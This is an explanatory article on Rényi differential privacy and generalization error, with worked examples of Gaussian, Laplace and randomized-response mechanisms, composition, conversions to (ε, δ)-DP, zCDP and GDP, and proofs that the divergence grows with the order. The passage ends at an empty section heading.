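# Rényi differential privacy and generalization bounds: the order parameter and group privacy

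## Generalization error, privacy and the distance between distributions

Rényi differential privacy (RDP) is a property of randomized algorithms that take a dataset as input. An algorithm has this property if replacing any one record in the dataset changes the probability distribution of its output by no more than a fixed amount, as measured by a Rényi divergence. Mironov (2017) proposed RDP in *Rényi Differential Privacy* to protect the people whose records make up the data. It relaxes differential privacy, a widely used mathematical definition of privacy for statistical analysis. RDP also matters for machine learning, because a model that depends only weakly on each of its training records should do about as well on new data as it did in training.

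### Performance in training and on new data

A dataset S consists of N records Z_1, …, Z_N, drawn independently from one unknown distribution. A record might hold a patient's blood measurements and diagnosis. A learning algorithm maps the dataset to an output W, such as a trained model. The algorithm may use randomness, so a fixed dataset gives a distribution of possible outputs. The privacy literature calls such a randomized map a mechanism.

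A loss function ℓ(w, z) scores how badly the output w does on the record z, with 0 for a perfect result. The population loss of w is its expected loss on a new record from the same distribution, and the empirical loss is its average loss on the N training records. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, define the generalization error as the difference between the two:

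gen(W, S) = (population loss of W) − (1/N) · [ℓ(W, Z_1) + … + ℓ(W, Z_N)]

Users of the model care about its population loss, but the algorithm cannot compute it because the data distribution is unknown. The algorithm uses the empirical loss instead, and the generalization error is the difference between the two.

A model that memorizes its training data can have a large generalization error. Suppose a lookup table predicts a disease from two continuous blood measurements. For a patient in the table it returns the stored diagnosis, and for anyone else it flips a coin. Let the loss be 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. The empirical loss is then 0. New patients practically never match a stored patient exactly, so the population loss is 1/2, and so is the generalization error, however many records the table holds. If 30% of patients are ill, a model that answers "healthy" for everybody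 has a population loss of 0.3 and, on average over datasets, an empirical loss of 0.3, so its expected generalization error is zero. This model is still useless, because a small generalization error only means that a model performs about as well on new data as in training.

A large gap of this kind is usually called overfitting, and it also occurs without a lookup table. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) cite competitions run by Kaggle, where participants submit a model, see its score on a fixed test set, and submit again. The organizers then score the best entries on a second test set that nobody has used. Comparing the two scores often reveals significant overfitting to the first set, although no participant saw its records directly.

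The generalization error is random because both S and W are. The bounds below concern its expected value over the draw of the dataset and the randomness of the algorithm, so the gap can still be large for an unlucky dataset. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, rank guarantees in expectation as the least specific kind, below those that hold with high probability.

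The running example uses a dataset of N = 100 records, each a number between 0 and 1. The algorithm outputs W, the average of the records plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ = 0.1. The loss on a record z is |W − z|, capped at 1. If the records are fair coin flips (0 or 1 with equal probability), the expected population loss is almost exactly 0.5 and the expected empirical loss is 0.495. The true generalization error is therefore about 0.005, the value to compare with the bounds.

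### Neighbouring datasets and differential privacy

Classical learning theory bounds overfitting by the richness of the set of models an algorithm can choose from. This works badly for large neural networks. As Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues recount, such networks can fit completely random labels, so any bound that has to cover every model in the set is almost uninformative. Another approach measures how much the algorithm's output changes when the data change a little.

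Two datasets are neighbours if they have the same size and differ in one record. (Mironov leaves the notion of adjacent inputs open to suit the application; typically the difference is the contribution of one person.) A randomized algorithm satisfies ε-differential privacy, or ε-DP, if for every pair of neighbours S and S′ and every set A of outputs

Pr[W ∈ A | S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[W ∈ A | S′].

S and S′ can be swapped, so the probability of any event changes by at most a factor of e^ε in either direction. Mironov explains the guarantee from the perspective of a person worried about the possible consequences of contributing her record. At ε = 0.1, if an output that is bad for her has probability 10% with some other record in place of hers, it has probability between about 9.0% and 11.1% with her own.

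Pure ε-DP is a strict requirement, and the noisy average fails it for every ε. Replacing one record can move the average by 0.01, and far out in the tails the ratio between the two Gaussian densities grows without limit. The usual relaxation, (ε, δ)-DP, adds a small constant:

Pr[W ∈ A | S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[W ∈ A | S′] + δ.

(ε, δ)-DP is often described as "ε-DP except with probability δ". Mironov objects that a single (ε, δ) statement covers two very different kinds of failure, since within the remaining probability δ the protection may weaken by degrees or the secret may be revealed completely. For example, an algorithm that only publishes each record in full with probability δ, independently of the others, can reveal secrets completely and still satisfy (0, δ)-DP. With a million records and δ = 0.001, it exposes about a thousand people. The standard advice is therefore to keep δ far below 1/N,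 where N is the number of records.

The noisy average satisfies (ε, δ)-DP for a range of pairs. A condition that Mironov quotes, valid for ε below 1, gives roughly ε = 0.49 at δ = 0.00001 and ε = 0.38 at δ = 0.001. No single pair fully describes the algorithm, which was one of his reasons for using Rényi divergences.

Privacy helps a model generalize by limiting how much any one training record can affect the output. Suppose one model is trained on S and a second on S with the record Z_i replaced by a fresh one. The second model was trained without Z_i, so its expected loss on Z_i is exactly the expected population loss. If the replacement hardly changes the distribution of the output, the first model must have nearly the same expected loss on Z_i. This holds for each of the N records, so the average training loss cannot be far below the population loss.

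Dwork and colleagues, who describe this argument as folklore among specialists, state that for a loss between 0 and 1, an (ε, δ)-DP algorithm has an expected generalization error of at most e^ε − 1 + δ in absolute value. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the bound is 0.105. It is uninformative for the lookup table, because changing one record always changes the table, so δ must be 1. For the noisy average, the bound depends heavily on the chosen (ε, δ) pair. The pair (0.49, 0.00001), which is sensible for privacy, gives 0.63, a poor guarantee when the true value is near 0.005.

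### Total variation distance, KL divergence and mutual information

Sharper results require a measure of the distance between two output distributions. For example, an algorithm that answers only yes or no might answer yes with probability 0.75 on dataset S and 0.5 on a neighbour S′. We call these output distributions P and Q, respectively.

The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to the same event. It lies between 0 and 1, and in the example it is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. Someone who sees the answer and guesses which of two equally likely datasets produced it will be wrong with probability at least (1 − TV)/2, which here is 37.5%, against 50% for a blind guess. When ε = 0, (ε, δ)-DP limits the total variation distance between neighbours to δ. For the noisy average this distance is at most 0.04, so the algorithm is (0, 0.04)-DP,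 and the folklore bound drops from 0.63 to 0.04. These parameters are by far the better choice for bounding generalization error, although a δ of 0.04 would be unacceptable as a privacy guarantee for 100 people.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the expected logarithm of the ratio of the two densities, with the expectation under P:

KL(P‖Q) = E_P[log(P/Q)].

All logarithms here are natural. For the yes-or-no algorithm, the sum is 0.75 · log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 · log(0.25/0.5) = 0.131. In the other direction, KL(Q‖P) is 0.144, so the KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The asymmetry can be much larger. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues compare a fair die with a loaded one that always lands on even numbers. The divergence of the loaded die from the fair one is log 2, or 0.693. The reverse divergence is infinite, because the fair die can land on odd numbers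 and the loaded one cannot. The divergence is also infinite for the lookup table, where each of two neighbouring datasets leads to an output that is impossible under the other.

The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same standard deviation τ is the squared difference of their means divided by 2τ². For the noisy average, this is at most 0.01² / (2 · 0.1²) = 0.005 between neighbours. The tails that ruled out pure ε-DP add little to the KL divergence, because it is an average and outputs far in the tails are very rare.

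Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q) / 2).

For the yes-or-no example, the inequality gives a bound of √(0.131/2) = 0.256, barely above the true distance of 0.25. For the noisy average, it gives 0.05, where the true distance is 0.04. Once the KL divergence reaches 2, the bound is at least 1 and gives no information, because total variation distance never exceeds 1. The inequality is useful here because KL divergences are often easy to compute or add up, and it turns them into bounds on total variation distance. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) uses it to get from a KL bound between neighbours to a total variation bound, which limits the expected generalization error.

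Both measures compare the outputs on two fixed datasets. Mutual information, I(S;W), instead measures how much the output W depends on the dataset S as a whole. It is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of S and W and the product of their marginals. For example, the dataset could be a single fair coin flip that the algorithm reports correctly with probability 0.75 and reversed with probability 0.25. The two matching combinations then have probability 0.375 each and the two mismatched ones 0.125 each, while under independence all four would have probability 0.25. The mutual information is 0.131. It would be log 2 = 0.693 if the report were always correct, and 0 if the report were independent of the flip.

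The value 0.131 appears again because mutual information equals an average of KL divergences. The average is over datasets, and each term is the divergence of one dataset's output distribution from the overall output distribution. In the coin example, the overall distribution is an even split between the two reports, so each term again compares 0.75 with 0.5. *Upper Bounds on the Generalization Error of Private Algorithms for Discrete Data* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Bassi and Skoglund, 2021) uses this identity, which makes it possible to turn a statement about pairs of datasets into one about I(S;W).

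### Sub-Gaussian losses

Information about the data does harm only to the extent that the loss can fluctuate. If every model had the same loss on every record, even the lookup table would generalize perfectly. The condition that bounds the fluctuations is sub-Gaussianity. For a fixed output w, let L = ℓ(w, Z) be the loss on a random record. The loss is σ-sub-Gaussian if, for every w and every real number λ,

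E[exp(λ(L − E[L]))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2).

The right-hand side is exactly what a Gaussian with standard deviation σ would give, so large deviations of the loss are no harder to control than that Gaussian's.

A loss in [0,1] satisfies the condition with σ = 1/2, whatever the distribution of the data. Among random variables between 0 and 1, a fair coin with values 0 and 1 has the largest standard deviation, 1/2. Hoeffding's lemma extends this bound from the standard deviation to the exponential moments in the definition, and gives σ = (b − a)/2 for a loss between a and b. For the coin at λ = 2, the left-hand side of the condition is 1.54 and the right-hand side is 1.65.

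For a w fixed in advance, averaging the loss over N independent records reduces its sub-Gaussian parameter from σ to σ/√N, which is 0.05 for a loss in [0,1] and N = 100. Xu and Raginsky build on this, and their results also cover unbounded losses that are sub-Gaussian, whereas the folklore bound above needs a bounded range.

### From Rényi differential privacy to generalization

These quantities form a chain of inferences:

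RDP → KL bound between neighbours → bound on I(S;W) → bound on the expected generalization error

RDP bounds the Rényi divergence of some order α between the outputs on neighbouring datasets. The KL divergence is the Rényi divergence of order 1, and the divergence never decreases as the order grows, so a guarantee at any order above 1 also bounds the KL divergence. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) treats a KL bound of ε between neighbours and (1, ε)-RDP as the same property. Because the records are independent, a bound on the effect of each record leads to a bound on the mutual information I(S;W) between the whole dataset S and the output W. By a theorem of Xu and Raginsky, the expected generalization error is then at most proportional to the square root of I(S;W)/N.

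At the first arrow, a Rényi bound of order below one does not imply a bound on the KL divergence, so the argument has to go through total variation instead. Mironov's definition excludes these orders. Group privacy extends a guarantee for datasets that differ in one record to datasets that differ in several. *On the Generalization Error of Differentially Private Algorithms via Typicality* (Liu, Shiu and colleagues, 2026) uses it at the second arrow to bound I(S;W), by comparing each possible dataset with a nearby representative.

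## What Rényi differential privacy requires

Rényi differential privacy requires a bound on a Rényi divergence. Mironov defined it this way partly because no single (ε, δ) pair fully describes the privacy that Gaussian noise provides.

### Why one (ε, δ) pair is not enough

From here on, the dataset in the running example holds N = 1,000 records between 0 and 1, and the algorithm outputs their average plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation s = 0.01. The sensitivity Δ of a statistic is the most it can change when one record changes, which for this average is 0.001. The earlier version had 100 records, noise of 0.1 and a sensitivity of 0.01. The noise and the sensitivity are now both ten times smaller, so the ratio Δ/s is still 0.1 and neighbouring datasets are exactly as hard to tell apart as before. The KL divergence between their outputs is still at most 0.005, and the total variation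 distance is still at most 0.04.

Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, give the exact δ that Gaussian noise achieves at each ε. With μ = Δ/s and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian,

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

For the noisy average, μ = 0.1 and the formula gives these pairs:

| ε | Smallest valid δ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 |
| 0.1 | 0.0088 |
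| 0.2 | 0.00094 |
| 0.3 | 0.000044 |
| 0.34 | 0.00001 |

All five guarantees hold at once, and none implies the others. If the data holder publishes only the last pair, readers cannot rule out an algorithm that prints the whole dataset with probability 0.00001 and otherwise prints nothing. The noisy average, by contrast, never reveals a record with certainty.

The problem grows when an analyst runs several private computations on the same data. Advanced composition theorems keep the total ε low in exchange for a larger δ, but each use of one requires choosing a new δ, and Mironov calls the result a combinatorial explosion of parameters. He also cites a proof that finding the best overall (ε, δ) pair for mechanisms with different parameters is #P-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist.

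### The Rényi divergence above order one

Let P and Q be the output distributions on two neighbouring datasets, and draw an output W from P. The privacy loss is the log-ratio

L = log(P(W)/Q(W)).

A large positive L means that the output is much more likely under the first dataset than under the second. The loss is random because W is. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Rothblum, 2016) defines privacy by requiring that the mean of L, which is the KL divergence, be small and that the fluctuations of L around its mean be sub-Gaussian. Pure ε-DP requires that L never exceed ε.

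The Rényi divergence of order α > 1 lies between the mean and the maximum:

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α−1)) · log E_Q[(P/Q)^α] = (1/(α−1)) · log E_P[e^((α−1)L)].

The two forms are equal because taking the expectation under P instead of Q absorbs one factor of P/Q. The second form shows that α sets how strongly the average weights outputs with a large privacy loss.

When α is close to 1, e^((α−1)L) is close to 1 + (α−1)L, and the whole expression tends to the mean of L. Order 1 is therefore the KL divergence. As α grows without limit, the largest losses dominate the expectation, and D_∞ is the largest log-ratio that any output can produce. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) covers the properties of the whole family in detail. Mironov cautions that the KL divergence can be finite while D_α is infinite at every order above 1, so a KL bound alone does not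 imply any Rényi bound of higher order.

The yes-or-no algorithm from the previous section answers yes with probability 0.75 under P and 0.5 under Q. Its divergences are:

| Order | D_α(P‖Q) | D_α(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.131 | 0.144 |
| 2 | 0.223 | 0.288 |
| 16 | 0.386 | 0.647 |
| ∞ | 0.405 | 0.693 |

### The definition

A mechanism satisfies (α, ε)-RDP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets S and S′ with output distributions P and Q,

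D_α(P‖Q) ≤ ε.

The bound has to hold in both directions because S and S′ can be swapped. If the yes-or-no algorithm had only these two possible inputs, it would satisfy (2, 0.288)-RDP but not (2, 0.223)-RDP. At α = ∞, the definition is the same as ε-DP.

Rényi divergences are also defined for orders below 1, including negative ones, but Mironov's definition excludes them. *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy* (Riess, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) uses all orders from 0.5 upwards, because leaving out those between 0.5 and 1 weakens what one can conclude about an attacker's error rates, even for Gaussian noise.

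An RDP guarantee limits how much a person's record can change the probability of a bad outcome, but the limit depends on how likely the outcome already was. In Mironov's example of a (10, 0.1)-RDP mechanism, an outcome with probability 0.5 on one dataset has a probability between 0.419 and 0.586 on a neighbouring dataset. For an outcome with probability 0.001, the range is 0.00042 to 0.00218, so the probability may more than double. Under pure 0.1-DP, the probability of any outcome could rise by at most 10.5%. Mironov concedes that this dependence makes RDP harder to apply, since a person has to estimate her baseline risk before she can judge the added risk.

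### The curves of three mechanisms

With Gaussian noise, the privacy loss is itself Gaussian, which makes the divergence easy to derive. Suppose the two outputs have means m and m′ that differ by d = m − m′, and write W = m + sX with X a standard Gaussian. Then

L = [(W − m′)² − (W − m)²] / (2s²) = d²/(2s²) + (d/s) · X.

So L has mean d²/(2s²) and variance d²/s². For a Gaussian variable with mean a and variance v, the logarithm of E[e^(tL)] is ta + t²v/2. Setting t = α − 1 gives

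log E_P[e^((α−1)L)] = (α−1) · d²/(2s²) + (α−1)² · d²/(2s²) = (α−1) · α · d²/(2s²).

Dividing by α − 1 leaves αd²/(2s²). The means of neighbouring datasets differ by at most Δ, so the Gaussian mechanism satisfies RDP at every order α > 1 with

ε(α) = αΔ²/(2s²).

For the noisy average, Δ²/(2s²) = 0.000001/0.0002 = 0.005, so the curve is 0.005α. At order 16, the algorithm satisfies (16, 0.08)-RDP. No smaller ε is valid at any order, because two datasets that differ only in one record, which is 0 in one and 1 in the other, reach the bound exactly. The curve grows without limit as α increases, so the algorithm does not satisfy pure ε-DP for any finite ε.

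Randomized response is a method for surveys on sensitive yes-or-no questions. The mechanism reports the true answer with probability p, above 1/2, and the opposite answer otherwise. When the true answers differ between two datasets, the privacy loss is log(p/(1−p)) with probability p and minus that amount with probability 1 − p. This gives

ε(α) = (1/(α−1)) · log[p^α(1−p)^(1−α) + (1−p)^α p^(1−α)],

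with the limits (2p−1) · log(p/(1−p)) at order 1 and log(p/(1−p)) at order ∞.

The Laplace mechanism adds noise whose density falls off as e^(−|x|/b) on both sides of zero. Write r = Δ/b. The privacy loss equals r for outputs beyond one of the two means, −r beyond the other, and something in between for outputs between them. Integrating over these three stretches, Mironov obtains

ε(α) = (1/(α−1)) · log[(α/(2α−1)) · e^((α−1)r) + ((α−1)/(2α−1)) · e^(−αr)].

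The limits are r + e^(−r) − 1 at order 1 and r at order ∞.

To compare the curves, suppose the running example used Laplace noise with the same standard deviation of 0.01. Then b is about 0.0071 and r is 0.141. Randomized response has the same limit at order ∞ when p = 0.5353.

| Mechanism | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 16 | Order ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized response, p = 0.5353 | 0.0100 | 0.0198 | 0.101 | 0.141 |
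| Average with Laplace noise | 0.0095 | 0.0190 | 0.098 | 0.141 |
| Average with Gaussian noise | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.080 | ∞ |

Gaussian noise has about half the Rényi divergence of Laplace noise at low orders, but a larger divergence above roughly order 22. High orders matter for ruling out rare but severe privacy losses, whereas the generalization argument requires the KL divergence, which is the Rényi divergence of order 1.

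### Composition and post-processing

Learning algorithms often access the data many times, and each step may depend on the results of earlier ones. Under RDP, the ε values of the steps add up when the order α is fixed. Suppose one mechanism is (α, ε₁)-RDP, and a second mechanism, which takes both the dataset and the first output x, is (α, ε₂)-RDP for every fixed x. Mironov proves that releasing both outputs is (α, ε₁ + ε₂)-RDP.

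For the proof, fix two neighbouring datasets. On one of them the first output has density P₁(x) and the second has density P₂(y|x), and on the other dataset the densities are Q₁(x) and Q₂(y|x). The expectation inside the Rényi divergence of the pair (x, y) is

∫∫ [P₁(x)P₂(y|x)]^α [Q₁(x)Q₂(y|x)]^(1−α) dy dx
= ∫ P₁(x)^α Q₁(x)^(1−α) · [∫ P₂(y|x)^α Q₂(y|x)^(1−α) dy] dx.

The guarantee for the second mechanism bounds the inner integral by e^((α−1)ε₂) for every x. This constant factors out of the outer integral, and the guarantee for the first mechanism bounds what remains by e^((α−1)ε₁). Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives the bound ε₁ + ε₂.

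The order α stays the same, so whole curves can be added, even for mechanisms of different kinds. If the algorithm publishes ten noisy averages of the same data, each with fresh noise, the combined curve is 0.05α. A reader could average the ten numbers to reduce the noise to 0.01/√10, or about 0.0032. A single release with that much noise also has the curve 0.05α, so adding the curves does not overstate the privacy loss here.

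In practice an analyst can track a short list of orders. Mironov tested this on a mixture of randomized response, Laplace noise and Gaussian noise over up to 100 rounds. Twelve orders between 1.5 and 64, plus order ∞, gave almost the same bounds on the change in an event's probability as the best order in each case.

Post-processing is any further computation on the output that does not use the dataset again. It cannot increase the Rényi divergence: for any such computation g, even a randomized one,

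D_α(g(P)‖g(Q)) ≤ D_α(P‖Q).

The noisy average keeps its curve if someone rounds it, limits it to between 0 and 1, or uses it to choose between two medical treatments. The earlier definition by Dwork and Rothblum is not always preserved under such post-processing. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (which shares its main title with Dwork and Rothblum's paper), give an example where post-processing breaks the guarantee, but they also show that it can worsen the parameters by at most a constant factor.

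### Conversion to (ε, δ)-DP

An (α, ε)-RDP mechanism satisfies

(ε + log(1/δ)/(α−1), δ)-DP for every δ between 0 and 1.

The proof needs only Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability that a positive variable exceeds a threshold by its mean divided by the threshold. Applied to e^((α−1)L), whose mean is at most e^((α−1)ε), it gives

Pr[L > ε′] ≤ e^((α−1)(ε − ε′)).

The right-hand side equals δ when ε′ = ε + log(1/δ)/(α−1). Outputs with L ≤ ε′ are at most e^(ε′) times as likely on one dataset as on the other, and the remaining outputs have total probability at most δ.

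For the noisy average with δ = 0.00001, order 16 gives ε′ = 0.08 + 11.51/15 = 0.85. A higher order raises the first term and lowers the second, and the sum is smallest near order 49, where it is 0.485. A sharper conversion, which subtracts log(α)/(α−1) and adds log((α−1)/α), lowers this minimum to 0.375. The exact value from the Gaussian formula is 0.34, so converting from RDP overstates ε′ even with a good choice of order.

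This loss is small compared with the improvement RDP gives over many releases. Adding the parameters of ten releases that are each (0.34, 0.00001)-DP gives a guarantee of (3.4, 0.0001)-DP. Adding their RDP curves and then converting once, with the simple conversion, gives ε = 1.41 at the same δ. The exact value of ε is about 1.0.

An (ε, δ)-DP guarantee cannot in general be converted into an RDP guarantee. The algorithm that prints the dataset with probability 0.00001 satisfies (0, 0.00001)-DP, but its Rényi divergence is infinite at every order above 1 because it can produce outputs on one dataset that are impossible on a neighboring one. Such algorithms do not satisfy RDP for any finite ε, which is why Mironov calls RDP the strictly stronger definition.

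### One order, a whole curve and zCDP

(16, 0.08)-RDP bounds the Rényi divergence by 0.08 at order 16. The same bound holds at lower orders, since the divergence never decreases as the order grows. This guarantee alone gives no bound at orders above 16.

In *Lower Bounds for Rényi Differential Privacy in a Black-Box Setting*, Kutta, Askin and Dunsche (2022) define the height of the RDP curve at α as the largest D_α over all pairs of neighbouring datasets, which is the smallest valid ε at that order. Any neighbouring pair therefore gives a lower bound on the curve. To test an algorithm whose code is secret, they run it many times on two neighbouring datasets, estimate the two output densities, and compute a lower bound on the true ε that holds with, for example, 95% confidence. This test can refute a privacy claim but cannot confirm one, because another pair of datasets may have a larger D_α.

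Zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, replaces the curve by a straight line through the origin. In the definition of Bun and Steinke, a mechanism satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for all neighbouring datasets and all α > 1,

D_α(P‖Q) ≤ ρα.

The noisy average is 0.005-zCDP, and its true curve is this line. For zCDP, the best order in the conversion above has a closed form, which gives (ρ + 2√(ρ log(1/δ)), δ)-DP. The value 0.485 comes from this formula with ρ = 0.005.

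For other mechanisms, a linear bound can be loose. Bun and Steinke prove that ε-DP implies (ε²/2)-zCDP. With ε = 0.141, this bound is about 0.01α, which nearly matches the divergence of randomized response at orders 1 and 2. At order 16 it gives 0.16, although pure differential privacy limits the divergence to 0.141 at every order. zCDP can also be too strict, because it requires a finite bound at every order. An algorithm with a small divergence at order 16 and an infinite one at order 100 satisfies RDP at order 16 but is not ρ-zCDP for any ρ.

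Gaussian differential privacy, or GDP, does without divergences. Dong and colleagues imagine an attacker who sees the output and has to decide whether it came from S or S′. A mechanism satisfies μ-GDP if this is at least as hard, for all neighbouring datasets, as deciding from one draw whether a unit-variance Gaussian has mean 0 or mean μ. More exactly, an attacker who wrongly rejects S with probability a must wrongly accept it with probability at least

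Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − μ).

Gaussian noise satisfies this with μ = Δ/s, so the noisy average is 0.1-GDP. If the attacker tolerates a 5% false-alarm rate, she detects the changed record at most 6.1% of the time, compared with 5% if she ignored the output and guessed at random.

Every μ-GDP mechanism is (μ²/2)-zCDP, which gives ρ = 0.005 for μ = 0.1, but a (μ²/2)-zCDP mechanism need not be μ-GDP. Chen, Pandey and Awan (2026), in *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy*, found the smallest μ that ρ-zCDP guarantees and showed that it lies between √(πρ) and √(8ρ). For ρ = 0.005 it is about 0.125, so an analyst who knows only that the noisy average is 0.005-zCDP can claim 0.125-GDP and nothing stronger. No better proof can lower this value, because a randomized-response mechanism with the same zCDP guarantee is easier to attack than 0.1-GDP allows and attains the 0.125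 bound. Riess and colleagues prove a similar limit for RDP curves of any shape. The best possible conversion takes the strongest of the single-order bounds at each false-alarm rate, and improving on it would require knowing more about the mechanism than its curve.

### Machine-checked proofs

Sato (2026) checked much of this theory by computer in *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL*. Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every logical step is valid. Sato's library covers orders above 1 and continuous output distributions, which Gaussian noise requires. An earlier library in Lean, another proof assistant, covers RDP only for discrete outputs.

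The checked results include the Gaussian formula αd²/(2s²), post-processing, adaptive composition and three conversions to (ε, δ)-DP, including both conversions used above. The library is 18,043 lines long. Composition took far more work than the short calculation above, which writes P₂(y|x) as a density for every x and therefore requires a single reference measure that works for all x. No such measure exists if, for instance, the second mechanism repeats a real-valued first output. Sato avoids this problem by approximating the divergence with finitely many outcomes. The two approximation results took about 3,300 and 1,500 lines.

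The library also contains a bound for stochastic gradient descent with Gaussian noise, a common method for training neural networks privately. Each step uses a random batch that includes any given record with a small probability q, and this subsampling improves privacy. Sato describes his bound as rough. The sharper published analyses rely on a lemma in which ε shrinks in proportion to q², which he could not formalize. He gives a counterexample for a dataset with a single record, where the divergence shrinks only in proportion to q.

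The counterexample is narrow because it relies on Sato's version of the algorithm, which draws separate noise for each record in the batch and so adds none when the batch is empty. The usual algorithm adds noise once to the sum over the batch, so even an empty batch gives a noisy result. The noisy average uses every record, so none of its figures depend on the disputed lemma.

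## Why the divergence grows with the order, and the KL bound that follows

A privacy guarantee at order 2 or 16 also bounds the KL divergence, because D_α(P‖Q) never decreases as α grows. A few lines of algebra prove this. A geometric proof also shows how far a guarantee at a high order overstates the KL divergence.

### A proof from Jensen's inequality

By Jensen's inequality, E[h(X)] ≤ h(E[X]) for any concave function h, such as the logarithm.

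Let P and Q be the output distributions on two neighbouring datasets, and let L = log(P/Q) be the privacy loss of an output drawn from P. Fix an order β > 1 and write X = e^((β−1)L). Then

KL(P‖Q) = E_P[L] = (1/(β−1)) · E_P[log X] ≤ (1/(β−1)) · log E_P[X] = D_β(P‖Q).

For example, the earlier yes-or-no algorithm answers yes with probability 0.75 under P and 0.5 under Q. At β = 2, X is P/Q, which equals 1.5 with probability 0.75 and 0.5 with probability 0.25. The average of log X is 0.131, which is the divergence of order 1. The average of X is 1.25, and its logarithm, 0.223, is the divergence of order 2.

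The same idea works for any two orders with 1 < α < β. Let t = (α−1)/(β−1), which lies between 0 and 1, so that the function x^t is concave. Then

E_P[e^((α−1)L)] = E_P[X^t] ≤ (E_P[X])^t.

Taking logarithms and dividing by α − 1 gives D_α on the left. On the right, t/(α−1) equals 1/(β−1), which leaves D_β.

This proof comes from van Erven and Harremoës, and Mironov repeats it for orders from 1 upwards. The original also covers orders between 0 and 1, where the power function is convex. This reverses Jensen's inequality, but the factor 1/(α−1) is negative and reverses it back.

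### When the divergence is the same at every order

Jensen's inequality holds with equality here only if L takes the same value for every output that P can produce. Van Erven and Harremoës show that this happens exactly when P is Q conditioned on some event A. The divergence is then −log Q(A) at every order.

The loaded die that always lands on even numbers is an example, since its distribution is that of a fair die conditioned on an even result. Its KL divergence from the fair die is log 2, and so are its divergences at orders 16 and ∞. Bounding the KL divergence by the divergence at any order therefore gives its exact value.

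RDP rules out this case because it requires a finite bound in both directions, and the reverse divergence is infinite whenever Q can produce outputs outside A. So if a mechanism satisfies RDP at some order above 1, the KL divergence between its output distributions on two neighbours is strictly below the Rényi divergence at that order, unless the two distributions are identical.

### The slope of a convex curve

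The geometric proof uses the function

F(α) = log E_Q[(P/Q)^α] = (α−1) · D_α(P‖Q).

This function is convex, which means that its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. To see this, take two orders α and β and a weight t between 0 and 1. By Hölder's inequality,

E_Q[(P/Q)^(tα+(1−t)β)] ≤ (E_Q[(P/Q)^α])^t · (E_Q[(P/Q)^β])^(1−t),

and taking logarithms gives F(tα + (1−t)β) ≤ tF(α) + (1−t)F(β).

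van Erven and Harremoës reach convexity by a different route. They prove that −F(α) is the smallest value, over all distributions R, of

α · KL(R‖P) + (1−α) · KL(R‖Q).

For a fixed R, this expression is a straight line in α. The minimum of a family of straight lines is concave, so F is convex. *Relative Entropy via Distribution of Observables* (Androulakis and John, 2023) extends the result to quantum states by showing that the corresponding quantum divergence equals the Rényi divergence of two ordinary probability distributions.

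The proof also needs F(1) = 0. At order 1, E_Q[P/Q] is the total probability that P gives to outputs that Q can produce. This is 1 if P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, meaning that every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. The condition fails if P is a fair coin and Q always lands heads. Then E_Q[P/Q] is 1/2, and the formula would give F(1) = −0.693 because it leaves out tails, which Q never produces. The true divergence is infinite at every order from 1 upwards. An RDP guarantee with a finite ε excludes such pairs.

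With F(1) = 0, the Rényi divergence becomes

D_α(P‖Q) = (F(α) − F(1)) / (α − 1).

This is the slope of the secant, the straight line through the graph of F at 1 and at α. On a convex curve, the slope of a secant from a fixed point never decreases as its other end moves to the right. (For orders below one, the other end is to the left of 1.) So D_α never decreases as α grows.

As α approaches 1, the secant turns into the tangent. The derivative of F is

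F′(α) = E_Q[(P/Q)^α · log(P/Q)] / E_Q[(P/Q)^α].

At α = 1 the denominator is 1 and the numerator is E_P[log(P/Q)], so the tangent there has slope KL(P‖Q). A convex curve lies on or above its tangents, so F(α) ≥ (α−1) · KL(P‖Q). Dividing by α−1 gives D_α(P‖Q) ≥ KL(P‖Q) for every α > 1.

When two neighbouring datasets of 1,000 records have averages that differ by the full 0.001, the noisy average has F(α) = 0.005α(α−1), a parabola that is zero at α = 1. Its tangent there has slope 0.005, which is the KL divergence. At order 16 its height is 1.2, so the secant from α = 1 has slope 1.2/15 = 0.08, which is the divergence of order 16.

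### The KL bound between neighbours

Suppose a mechanism satisfies (α, ε)-RDP for some α ≥ 1. Then, for every pair of neighbouring datasets with output distributions P and Q,

KL(P‖Q) ≤ ε and KL(Q‖P) ≤ ε.

Mironov interprets this bound as a limit on what an attacker learns. Suppose an attacker knows that the dataset is either S or S′ and has prior odds for S against S′. Once she sees the output, Bayes' rule adds the privacy loss L to her log-odds. If S is the true dataset, the average shift is KL(P‖Q), so the output moves her log-odds towards the truth by at most ε on average. Pure ε-DP would limit every shift to ε.

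For the noisy average, the mean shift is at most 0.005. A single output can shift the log-odds much further, since L has a standard deviation of up to 0.1. But many of these shifts are toward the wrong dataset, and in the mean they largely cancel the shifts toward the right one, so the KL divergence can be much smaller than a bound on the typical size of the loss.

### How much a high order overstates the KL divergence

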